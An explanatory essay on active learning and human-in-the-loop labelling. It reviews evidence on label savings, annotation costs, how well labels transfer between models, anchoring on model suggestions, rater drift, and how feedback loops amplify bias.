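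People make more mistakes on borderline cases, which are the cases the model selects for labelling. If inspectors are right only 55% of the time about a part very close to the threshold, the team needs about 270 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the best active method still needs fewer labels than labelling randomly chosen examples when no rule fits the data perfectly. The main term in the number of labels is multiplied by a factor proportional to the lowest error rate that any rule of the allowed kind can reach, so the relative saving is large when a nearly perfect rule exists and modest when even the best rule is often wrong.

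Rare categories cause a different problem. In another of Dasgupta's examples, the data lie around a circle, and the points in one arc are negative. If that arc covers a fifth of the circle, about five random questions are enough, on average, to find a negative point, and halving then locates the two ends of the arc. If the arc covers a thousandth of the circle, the model may need about 1,000 questions to find a single negative point. Choosing the questions carefully doesn't help, because each positive answer rules out only one small stretch of the circle.

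Choosing which examples to label can help less when there are many input variables. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error rates for learning a function that is constant within regions and jumps at their edges. Ignoring constants, the error after n labels is n^(−1/d) with random labels and n^(−1/(d−1)) with chosen ones, where d is the number of variables. With 1,000 labels, that is 0.032 against 0.001 for two variables, and 0.50 against 0.46 for ten. But the gain can stay exponential even with many variables. Dasgupta describes such a case, in which the data are spread evenly over a sphere and the boundary between categories passes through its centre. Every such boundary splits the data in half, so neither category is rare.

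The model selects examples for people to label based on what it has learned so far. After only a few labels, it may be uncertain about examples that aren't useful to label, or make wrong predictions with high confidence on a kind of example missing from its training data.

### Uncertainty and diversity sampling

Most practical methods start with a small random set of labels and then choose the rest in rounds. In uncertainty sampling, the model gives a probability for each possible label of each unlabelled example, and people label the examples it is least sure about. One measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the highest probability. Another is the entropy,

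−sum of p × ln(p) over all possible labels.

A model's uncertainty about an example can be measured as 1 minus its highest category probability, or as entropy. With two categories, both measures are highest at 50–50 and rank examples in the same order. With three, they can disagree. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 are more uncertain than 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 by the first measure (0.55 against 0.50) but less uncertain by entropy (0.95 against 1.04).

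Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM on a Budget*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, warn that uncertainty sampling is shortsighted. If a model is uncertain about sarcasm, the method may select fifty similar sarcastic comments for labelling when five would have improved the model nearly as much. Their alternative goes through the examples in random order and requests each label with a probability based on the model's uncertainty. It needed up to 80% fewer labels than random sampling, but a large language model supplied the labels, so the result is only weak evidence of how much time people would save.

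Diversity sampling chooses examples to cover the whole collection. One such method, core-set, picks examples so that every unlabelled example is close to a labelled one in the model's internal representation. It avoids near-duplicates but can waste labels on easy cases. BADGE combines diversity with uncertainty by choosing examples that would change the model's parameters a lot and in different ways.

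### Google's ad-safety study

A Google study reports one of the largest savings. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), Krause and Chang describe training language models to recognise ads that break policy, such as clickbait. The method works in rounds:

1. A language model labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. A program groups similar ads within each category and looks for places where the two categories overlap.
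3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads that the model labelled differently, and sends them to experts.
4. Half of the method's purpose is measurement, so some of the experts' labels go into a test set and the rest into training the next model.
5. The rounds continue until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

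kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction matters when one label is very common. If two reviewers each call 95% of ads benign, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47.

Google compared models trained this way with models trained on about 100,000 crowdworkers' labels.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
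|---|---|---|
| Expert labels used for training | About 450 | About 250 |
| Experts' agreement with each other | .81 | .78 |
| Crowd labels' agreement with experts | .59 | .41 |
| Smaller model (1.8 billion parameters), crowd labels → expert labels | .24 → .25 | .13 → .13 |
| Larger model (3.25 billion parameters), crowd labels → expert labels | .36 → .56 | .23 → .38 |

The larger model improved considerably. The smaller one hardly changed, although matching 100,000 labels with a few hundred is a saving in itself.

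However, the experts' ads were much better labelled as well as better chosen. The study didn't train a model on randomly chosen ads with expert labels, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of ads. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above about .8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. The chosen ads also included a higher share that broke the policy, about 40% compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ads. A shortage of bad ads probably doesn't explain the gain, since 5% of 100,000 is 5,000, but many of those 5,000 labels may have been wrong. The test ads were selected in the same way as the experts' training ads, which may also have favoured the models trained on those ads.

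The method saved less of people's time than the number of labels suggests. The easier task needed about 250 test ads as well as the training ads, which numbered about 400 by the lower of Google's two figures. Two experts rated each ad, so the task took roughly 1,300 expert judgements. That is cheaper than 100,000 crowd labels if an expert judgement costs less than about 77 times the price of a crowd label.

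### How reliable the gains are

Comparisons that use labels of equal quality usually find smaller gains. One of the better results is in *Stable AGN/SFG classification with minimal labels* (2026), which sorts galaxies into those with an active nucleus and those that are mainly forming stars. With 100 labels, active learning reached an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.899 for random sampling. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The result is an average over 1,000 runs, so luck can't explain it. But a method that used a fixed set of 100 labels, without any rounds of questions, reached 0.916, which is about 59% of the improvement over random sampling.

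Results on text have long been inconsistent. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested several methods of choosing which examples to label, using three kinds of model on four text-classification datasets. In 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and amount of data, at least one method did better than random sampling. But a team has to pick a method in advance, and an individual method did better than random sampling in only 60.9% of cases. Gains were more consistent on a second task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Small design decisions, such as which pretrained word representations a model started from, could also change the results.

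Those models are now old, and pretraining has since made it easier to learn from a few labels of any kind. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much different techniques improved an image classifier trained on randomly chosen labels. Active learning improved it by 1–4%, while pretraining and training on altered copies of the images improved it by up to 60%. Some active methods still helped a little when added to the other techniques. A team with few labels should therefore try those techniques first, since they need no further work from labellers.

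In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested four active learning methods with four language models. None of the methods was reliably better than random sampling at choosing comments to train a detector of anti-immigrant hostility on German TikTok. A program had already filtered the comments for relevance, which probably reduced how much active learning could help.

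Entropy sampling came closest to a consistent gain. With 530 human labels, its average F1 across the four models was about 0.707, compared with 0.691 for random sampling and 0.732 for all 3,800 labels. If F1 grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, the 530 chosen labels were as useful as about 1,140 random ones. This estimate is generous because it picks the best of four methods after seeing the results. Even so, at 8.3 cents per label, the saving is about $50.

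The evidence on comparisons of language-model outputs is also mixed. Asghari and colleagues found that choosing informative pairs helped when a simulated rater judged them. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used other models as judges, but found that choosing pairs had almost no advantage over random pairs in online DPO and made each cycle about 20 times as long.

Asghari's team picked pairs whose outcome was uncertain, while Oh's did nearly the opposite, picking prompts with varied responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. Such one-sided pairs tend to be uninformative, so the failure of Oh's method is only weak evidence against other ways of choosing pairs. Oh's method did seem to protect one model with 2 billion parameters, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs.

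Sometimes the order of questions affects only how soon a model improves. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes people correcting a system that looks for defects in 15 kinds of object. Active and passive questioning ended with practically equal accuracy on all 15. For metal nuts, active questioning reached that accuracy in 4 rounds instead of 9. People kept reviewing until they had corrected nearly all the available errors, so both orders covered much the same cases.

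### Labels tied to the model that chose them

A team often replaces its model after a year or two but keeps its labels, because the labels cost more than the model. This is a problem for active learning, because an example that is hard for one model may be easy for the next. When Lowell and colleagues trained one kind of model on examples chosen by another, it outperformed the same model trained on random examples in only 37.5% of cases. On film reviews, a neural network reached 67.2% accuracy with random examples and 65.1% with the same number chosen by an older kind of classifier. Labels for finding names in text transferred better.

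The problem seems smaller between similar modern models. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested transfers among BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three pretrained language models with the same basic design. They measured average performance as the dataset grew to 1,500 labels.

| Compared with random examples | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
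|---|---|---|---|
| 72 transfers, from the start | 40 | 15 | 17 |
| 72 transfers, ignoring the first 500 labels | 56 | 11 | 5 |
| 36 cases with no change of model, from the start | 25 | 9 | 2 |

Transfers tended to work better when the old and new models would have chosen similar examples in a similar order. The selection method affected this similarity more than the choice of models did. Of the 17 harmful transfers, 11 used entropy sampling and only 2 used BADGE. A team that expects to change models is therefore better off choosing examples for variety as well as uncertainty, and collecting more than a few hundred. The study doesn't cover changing to a much larger model or one with a very different design.

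Actively chosen examples also don't represent the data a model will be used on. In Google's data, about 40% of the chosen ads broke the policy, whereas fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait. To estimate how often its model will be wrong in use, a team needs a separate random sample, which people also have to label.

### Why practitioners avoid active learning

Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 120 who had used some computational method to cope with a lack of labels, 63 had tried active learning. The others gave these reasons for not using it:

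| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Not enough expertise | 49% |
| Too much work to set up | 37% |
| No suitable annotation tool, or none they knew of | 32% |
| Had never heard of it | 25% |
| Worry about a biased sample | 18% |
| Doubt that it works | 14% |
| Hard to estimate the benefit in advance | 12% |

Having to set up active learning put off more people than doubts about the method did. People who had used it were mostly satisfied. Of 33 projects since 2020 with human labellers, 91% succeeded. Respondents found active learning effective in 67% of the projects, and 28 of the 33 would use it again. The gap between 91% and 67% suggests that some projects would have succeeded without it.

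The survey probably overstates how common active learning is, because the researchers emailed 601 people who had written papers about it. A similar survey in 2009 found that 20% of respondents had used it, but the two samples differ too much to show a trend. People were already complaining in 2009 about setup and doubtful savings. They also complained about waiting for the model between rounds, but that seems to bother people less now. More than half of those asked in the new survey would accept a delay of a day.

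### What an answer costs

Active learning reduces the number of answers people must give, but the price of an answer varies widely. The TikTok project by Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $12 an hour, and its allotted times work out at about 11 seconds per judgement. Each finished label for a test comment cost more than a single judgement because several people labelled the comment.

Comparing two outputs takes longer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports times and prices from a project that trained reward models. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) measured how long evaluators took to make a judgement and then to explain it aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed people who compared two long answers about a document.

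On corrections, *SAM 3* (2025) reports how long it takes to label images for a model that outlines every object matching a phrase. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, compares how long experts take to produce a piece of work with how long they take to review one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) analyses these GDPval figures.

| Human work | Time | Price, where reported | Source |
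|---|---|---|---|
| Label a short comment | About 11 seconds | $0.083 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Compare two outputs | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10–0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Judge an item | 56–57 seconds | | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Explain that judgement aloud afterwards | 4.6–5.1 minutes more | | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Compare two long answers | 419 seconds | | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| Compare them and mark good and bad passages | 455 seconds | | CH-Wang and colleagues |
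| Label an image from scratch | 90 seconds | | *SAM 3* |
| Check and correct a model's labels | 50 seconds | | *SAM 3* |
| Produce a piece of professional work | 404 minutes | | *Counting the Bandages* |
| Review one | 109 minutes | | *Counting the Bandages* |

The price of a comparison also depends on how a team calculates it. Banerjee and colleagues put a human comparison at about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and one that models wrote and judged at 1 to 2 cents. They also found that buying a few human comparisons can be worse than buying none. One model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 of them, and it took about 6,000, at a cost of $7,800, to recover.

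Asking people for more detail about their judgement adds little time once they have read two long answers. Marking passages and ticking reasons took CH-Wang's annotators only 9% longer than choosing the better answer. A language model then used the marks to rewrite the answers, and the team trained a model on the improvements. Human judges scored it 169 Elo points above a model trained on the choices alone, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time. The margin of error was wide, but the approach may save more effort than choosing better examples would. When people are asked seems to matter, since explaining a judgement aloud afterwards took about five times as long as making it.

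Correcting a draft is cheaper than starting from scratch only if the draft is good enough. GDPval's formula for the expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − share of acceptable drafts) × time from scratch.

With GPT-5, the model took about 4.5 minutes and its drafts were better than the expert's work 39% of the time. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 11% less than the expert's 404 minutes. If fewer than 28% of drafts were acceptable, the expert would finish sooner without the model. *Counting the Bandages* points out that the formula assumes experts redo every failed draft completely. If all failures were trivial to fix, the work would be about 3.6 times as fast as without the model, so the saving depends heavily on how long repairs take. The formula also assumes that reviewers never miss a mistake. Better models have raised the share of acceptable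 drafts since then, but the 109 minutes of review will limit the saving until reviewing gets faster.

A language model may be a cheaper source of labels than people. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled almost 25,000 training comments for $28. Classifiers built on three of the four language models did better when trained on these labels than when trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. People still had to write the guidelines and label the test comments. When classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were wrong, they were more often over 90% confident, so a loop that sends only low-confidence cases to people would catch fewer of their mistakes.

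### Delay, retraining and scarce experts

Retraining between rounds usually costs little. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports fine-tuning a language model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples in about an hour, and puts the price of a suitable processor at $1.75 an hour. A team that collects 10,000 labels in 20 rounds of 500, and retrains on everything so far after each round, would process 105,000 examples in total. At that rate, the retraining would take about 10.5 hours and cost about $18. The labels would cost $5,000 to $10,000 at 50 cents to a dollar each, a common estimate for human annotation.

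The labeller's waiting time can cost more than the computing. One person takes about ten minutes to label a round of 50 TikTok comments. If the model then needs ten minutes to retrain and pick the next 50, the person spends half the time waiting. Larger rounds reduce the waiting, but the model can adjust its selections less often. In most studies nobody waits, because the researchers collect the labels beforehand and reveal them as the model selects examples.

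Rounds also make it harder to finish sooner by hiring more people. The Skywork project collected 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week from fewer than 20 trained annotators and took about nine months. A team with a fixed list of questions could split it among more annotators working at once, but in a loop each round has to wait for the one before.

The loop is hardest to schedule when the judgements need specialists. If three policy experts can each spare two hours a week and need two minutes per judgement, the 1,300 judgements in Google's easier task would take them more than seven weeks. Experts' time is also the most worth saving, so the loop is most useful in these same cases.

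### A worked budget

Suppose a company needs labels for 4,000 randomly chosen examples to train a classifier to the accuracy it wants. Setting up active learning takes an engineer 40 hours at $75 an hour, or $3,000, and each of ten rounds costs $50 for computing and coordination. The loop therefore adds $3,500 to the cost of labelling. These figures are invented, but they are modest for a company new to active learning. The table shows how much the company gains or loses if the loop reduces the number of labels it needs by 10% or 50%.

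| Price of a label | 10% fewer labels | 50% fewer labels |
|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (crowdworker, short text) | −$3,468 | −$3,340 |
| $1.30 (crowdworker, comparison) | −$2,980 | −$900 |
| $5 (three minutes of a specialist at $100 an hour) | −$1,500 | +$6,500 |
| $20 (twelve minutes of the same specialist) | +$4,500 | +$36,500 |

If the loop halves the number of labels needed, it saves money when each label costs more than $1.75. If it reduces the number by only a tenth, each label has to cost more than $8.75. When labels are cheap, the company would do better to buy more of them than to use the loop.

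Replacing the model can turn the saving into a loss. With $5 labels and a 50% saving, the company might switch to a model that learns nothing useful from the first 2,000 labels. It would then buy another 2,000 and run ten more rounds, bringing the total to $24,000. A random dataset of 4,000 labels would have cost $20,000 and served both models, so a gain of $6,500 would become a loss of $4,000. This is the worst case, and the results on transformers suggest that most transfers between similar models go better.

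The company could also choose varied examples once, without any rounds. In the galaxy study, a fixed set of labels achieved about 59% of the gain from active learning. If a one-off choice similarly cut the number of labels by 30% instead of 50%, and cost $500 to set up, the company would save $5,500 at $5 per label. The full loop would then save only $1,000 more, and the company would have to wait through ten rounds.

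Lowell's results show that the company can't use someone else's study to predict how much it would save. It could run a pilot with 400 random labels and 400 chosen ones, then test both models on a separate random sample. At $5 each, the 400 random labels would cost $2,000, though the company could keep them for training. But Lowell and colleagues warn that a method that is ahead early may not stay ahead as the dataset grows.

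## What repeated rounds do to the people and the model

By the tenth round, people are judging a model that earlier answers shaped, and they may be picking up its biases while it learns theirs. Their answers may therefore be less good than those from the first round, although the budget above treats them as equal. Repetition can bring out what people know or only what they were already inclined to believe, depending largely on how much information each round brings in from outside the loop.

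### A chain of learners with nothing from outside

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied the extreme case, in which no outside data enters the process. In iterated learning, each person learns from examples produced by someone who learned the same way, as children learn a language from adults who learned it as children. If every learner is Bayesian and all share one prior, the beliefs of successive learners converge to that prior, whatever the first learner was taught.

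Suppose labellers train one another. The guidelines tell them to prefer the shorter of two good answers, but each newcomer sees only one choice by the previous labeller and has to guess the rule from it. Every newcomer starts with a prior of 0.7 for "prefer longer" and 0.3 for "prefer shorter". A labeller who follows the "longer" rule picks the longer answer 80% of the time, and one who follows the "shorter" rule picks it 20% of the time. Each round has three steps:

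1. The newcomer updates on the choice. If it was the longer answer, the probability of the "longer" rule rises to 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.903. If it was the shorter one, the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.368.
2. The newcomer adopts one of the two rules at random, with these probabilities.
3. The newcomer makes a choice by that rule, and the next labeller learns from it.

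If the first labeller in the chain follows the guidelines, the second adopts the "longer" rule with probability 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368, or about 0.48. A labeller who comes after someone following the "longer" rule adopts it with probability 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368, or about 0.80. Combining the two cases gives a probability of 0.63 for the third labeller and 0.68 for the fourth, and it keeps rising towards 0.70. If the first labeller follows the "longer" rule instead, the probabilities for the next three are 0.80, 0.73 and 0.71, also approaching 0.70.

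The probability settles there because the prior reproduces itself. When 70% of labellers follow the "longer" rule, newcomers see longer and shorter choices exactly as often as their prior leads them to expect. Some become more confident in the "longer" rule and others less, and the average stays at 0.70:

0.7 × 0.796 + 0.3 × 0.475 = 0.70.

More data per round only delays this result. If each newcomer saw ten choices instead of one, the first would adopt the wrong rule only 4% of the time, and the chain would need about 12 rounds to get halfway to 0.70. It would still end at 0.70, and the guidelines would by then have no influence on which rule newcomers adopt.

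The proof assumes that learners share a prior, know how reliably each rule produces each choice, learn only from their predecessor, and adopt a belief in proportion to its probability. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, explains that learners who always adopt the most probable belief can amplify a bias instead of reproducing it. In the example, such labellers would copy whichever choice they saw, and the chain would settle at 0.50. But if their prior for the "longer" rule were above 0.8, a single choice could never change their minds, and everyone after the first labeller would follow that rule. In the simulations Kirby describes, a very slight preference for regular grammar produced languages as regular as a strong preference did. The fewer examples each learner saw, the more regular the languages became.

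Experiments with people also show small biases adding up. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which participants learned an invented language that marked plurals with "fip" or "tay" at random. Most participants reproduced the mixture fairly faithfully. But when each participant learned from the one before, the mixture usually turned into a rule within five rounds, with some nouns always taking "fip" and others "tay". Smith and colleagues also argue that learning from several people at once can hide a bias, because each person's accidental patterns differ and tend to cancel out. Pooling many raters' answers gives a team some of this protection, but not against a bias the raters all share.

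Outside data changes the probability at which the chain settles. Suppose each newcomer also sees one choice by the person who wrote the guidelines, who follows the "shorter" rule with the same 80% reliability. The probability of the "longer" rule then settles at 0.50 instead of 0.70. With five of these choices per newcomer, it settles at 0.12. Scores from a reward model trained on the chain's own choices would not have this effect.

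In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran two models in a loop with no people or outside data. One model drew a picture, the other described it, and the first drew a new picture from the description, for 100 rounds. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. The endpoints of 700 runs, which started from 100 deliberately varied prompts, fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and grand interiors, though the number of groups depends partly on the grouping method. Neither model was trained during the loop, so the drift came from what the models already tended to draw and describe. Hintze and colleagues suggest that human involvement might preserve variety, but they did not test this.

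### Using a chain to measure what people believe

If a chain of learners ends at their prior, a researcher can use a chain to find that prior, even when nobody could state it. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, a review of research methods, describes how Griffiths, Christian and Kalish did this with categories. Each participant inferred a rule from a few examples, and that rule generated the next participant's examples. The researchers also ran chains within one person, because a chain of different people measures a prior only if they all share it. In an earlier experiment that Hintze's team cites, people passed on relationships between two quantities, and the chains tended towards a rising straight line whatever relationship the first person saw.

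Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, which Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths introduced in 2007, also relies on a chain whose endpoint doesn't depend on its start. Ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo is a computing method for sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate. It moves from option to option by a rule that makes it visit each one in proportion to its probability. In Sanborn and Griffiths's version, a person's choices take the place of the rule:

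1. The program shows a drawing of an animal and a slightly altered copy, and asks which is more likely to be a giraffe.
2. The chosen drawing becomes the current one, and the program alters it again.
3. After many choices, the researcher counts how often the chain visited each kind of drawing.

The method assumes that a person chooses drawing A over drawing B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), where p is the probability the person implicitly gives each drawing. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with probabilities in place of exponentiated scores. Suppose the person gives a long neck a probability of 0.7 and a short neck, the only other option, 0.3. The chain then moves to the long neck 70% of the time when it is at the short one, and to the short neck 30% of the time when it is at the long one. The two kinds of move balance when the chain spends 70% of its time at the long neck, since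 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. The researcher can therefore estimate the person's 0.7 by counting how often the chain is at the long neck.

Someone who always chose the likelier drawing would send the chain to the long neck and keep it there, so the method needs people's choices to vary. A team could use the method to learn what its labellers expect a good answer to look like, but it would need other evidence to find out whether they are right.

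### When the model decides what people see

Unlike Griffiths and Kalish's learners, a recommendation system controls which examples come next, because it learns from ratings of the items it selects to show. Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020) extended the theory of iterated learning to such systems and tested it with simulated users in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*.

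A system may never correct an underestimate of what a person likes, because it stops collecting ratings for whatever it stops showing. Suppose a film site shows a genre only while it estimates at least a 50% chance that the viewer will like such a film, and its estimate for each genre starts at Beta(2,2), which has a mean of 0.5. A viewer who likes 60% of documentaries dislikes the first one. The distribution becomes Beta(2,3), the mean falls to 0.4, and the site never shows this viewer another documentary. At least 40% of such viewers would lose the genre this way. If the site overrates a genre, it keeps showing those films and collects the ratings that correct its mistake.

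In the main simulation, a program learned to separate relevant from irrelevant items, starting from 100 labelled examples of each. It then chose one item per round for 200 rounds, and the simulated user labelled each one correctly. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of choosing: a filter that favoured items the program predicted to be relevant, active learning that picked the items with the most uncertain predictions, and random selection. They ran the simulation 40 times.

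With the filter, the program classified fewer and fewer items as relevant. The share of relevant items that it gave less than a 50% chance of being relevant rose from about 3.5% at the start to 4% at the end, and a real user might never have seen those items. The increase was small but consistent across runs. Random selection had no clear effect, and active learning had little.

The filter did far more damage with real film ratings. The researchers used the ratings of one person who had rated more than 2,300 films on the site MovieLens, and revealed each rating only when the program selected that film. With the filter, the program eventually hid 75% of the films this person liked. The filter also increased the number of liked films that were hidden for seven other users. The program had data only on the films' genres, which may have made it more likely to rule out good ones.

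More feedback made the problem worse. In the main simulation, the number of hidden relevant items grew by 1.2 standard deviations when the user labelled everything and by 0.8 when the user labelled half. It hardly changed when the user labelled one item in a hundred. A team that responds to poor recommendations by asking users to rate more of the recommended items could therefore hide more relevant ones.

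Random audit samples are the obvious remedy. The theory allows some items to be drawn at random, but Sun and colleagues set this share to zero in their experiments and tested random selection only when it applied to every item, so their results don't show how small a random share would be enough. An audit can also fail if people choose which items to answer. When Sun and colleagues simulated users who were ten times as likely to label relevant items as irrelevant ones, the program judged too many items relevant even with random selection.

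### Accepting the model's suggestions

Human-in-the-loop training often saves labour by having the model produce a label or draft for people to check. These reviewers may then accept an answer they would not have given themselves, an effect known as anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, some of whom worked unaided while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The main task was to label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

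| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the people's labels | .47 | .79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The effect was about as strong when people were told on screen that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions also didn't save time. People who saw them took seconds longer, which may be because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers.

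These themes are open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show which labels were better. GPT-4 may have found themes that people missed. But its F1 score rose by .32 without any change to the model, so a team that scored GPT-4 against the assisted labels would badly overestimate how well it matched people's independent judgement. If the team then trained the next model on those labels, it would treat many of GPT-4's judgements as human ones.

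*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which the questions had right answers. The researchers asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions against tables from company reports. They told the workers that the figures came from an AI, but had prepared them themselves and planted several kinds of error. The workers caught 82% of miscopied digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Checking therefore worked worst on the errors where a human expert's knowledge would have helped most.

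All the participants saw suggestions, so the study can't separate anchoring from the difficulty of the task. It does test several ways of making people check more carefully:

- A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.
- Starting with three wrong suggestions did not make people more alert to later errors than starting with three right ones.
- Having to type in the right figure made people reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics.

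People who distrusted AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues recommend measuring raters' attitudes to AI and recruiting a varied group, but they did not test whether choosing raters this way improves the labels.

### Blind labels

The surest way to prevent anchoring on a suggestion is to hide it. The unaided group in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows that this can make a large difference, but the effect may be much smaller on other tasks. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 short texts, and agreed with the model 70–80% of the time. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, and they went back to showing them. With two annotators and so few texts, the study is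 weak evidence that anchoring was harmless, but the extra time is a real drawback of hiding the labels.

A team can limit the extra labelling time by hiding the model's suggestions for only a random tenth of the items. If blind labels take 50% longer, the total labelling time rises by 5%. The team can then compare how often people agree with the model when they can see its answer and when they can't. A hundred blind items would easily reveal a gap of 40 percentage points, but detecting a gap of 5 points would take many more.

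Another design asks each person to judge twice. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents that receive faulty data, had people judge 100 runs without seeing the automatic verdicts. The researchers locked these answers, then revealed the verdicts and the reasons for them. After seeing them, people agreed with 84% of the verdicts on whether the agent had solved the task and 89% of those on whether it had noticed the faulty data. The researchers treat the blind answers as the main evidence because seeing the verdicts could have anchored the later ones.

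*WhoSaidIt* (2026) uses the same order for labels describing a speaker. It shows annotators the model's answer because the model had correctly labelled some cases they overlooked, including an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Showing the answer second lets annotators catch what they missed while keeping a record of what they thought before seeing it. The project did not compare this order with any other.

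Hiding an automated judge's verdicts from annotators can change a result considerably. For *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators judged whether predictions matched later papers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their labels gave very different results from an earlier set that the team had reconciled. The annotators also disagreed with one another and had briefer instructions than the judge, so anchoring was probably only one of the causes.

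### Changing standards and tired raters

People's standards can shift even when no suggestion is on the screen. In 2024 Shreya Shankar and colleagues described "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but they worked out many of them only as they graded. The shift can reflect new knowledge, as it did for the physiologist who noticed the nutrient gel, but a model trained on all the grades together learns from two different standards. The study was too small to measure how often standards shift in this way.

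Standards can also shift because successful training makes bad cases rarer. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people judged whether dots were blue or purple. When the researchers made blue dots rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it. Raters who look for rude answers might begin to reject merely blunt ones as the model becomes more polite.

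To detect a change in raters' standards, a team can mix outputs from the first round into later batches. Suppose raters approved 80% of these outputs at first and now approve 70% of the same outputs. If they approve 75% of the new model's outputs, the model has improved, even though the approval rate fell from 80% in the first round to 75%. The problem is smaller when raters compare outputs, because there is no pass mark, but their reasons for preferring one output can still change.

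The evidence on fatigue is more limited. Beck's participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. They may have sped up because of tiredness or practice. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy before adjustment for other characteristics, but slower workers did somewhat better after adjustment. The task had only ten tables, so it provides little evidence of how labellers perform in their eighth hour of work, and the study did not test breaks or shorter sessions.

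### Judgements that shift after contact with a biased model

Hiding the model's answer until people have given their own keeps them from copying it, but they can still learn the model's bias over many rounds. Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Each answer was correct for half of the sets, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased.

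The classifier enlarged the bias for much the same reason that learners who adopt the most probable belief can amplify a prior. It gives the more likely label every time instead of choosing labels in proportion to their probability. The researchers confirmed this by training it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". Because the faces didn't help predict the labels, the classifier's best strategy was to answer "more sad" every time, and it did. When they added the same 3-point bias to otherwise correct labels, the classifier's bias was also 3 points. Noisy human labels therefore allow a small shared bias to grow, even in supervised training without RLHF.

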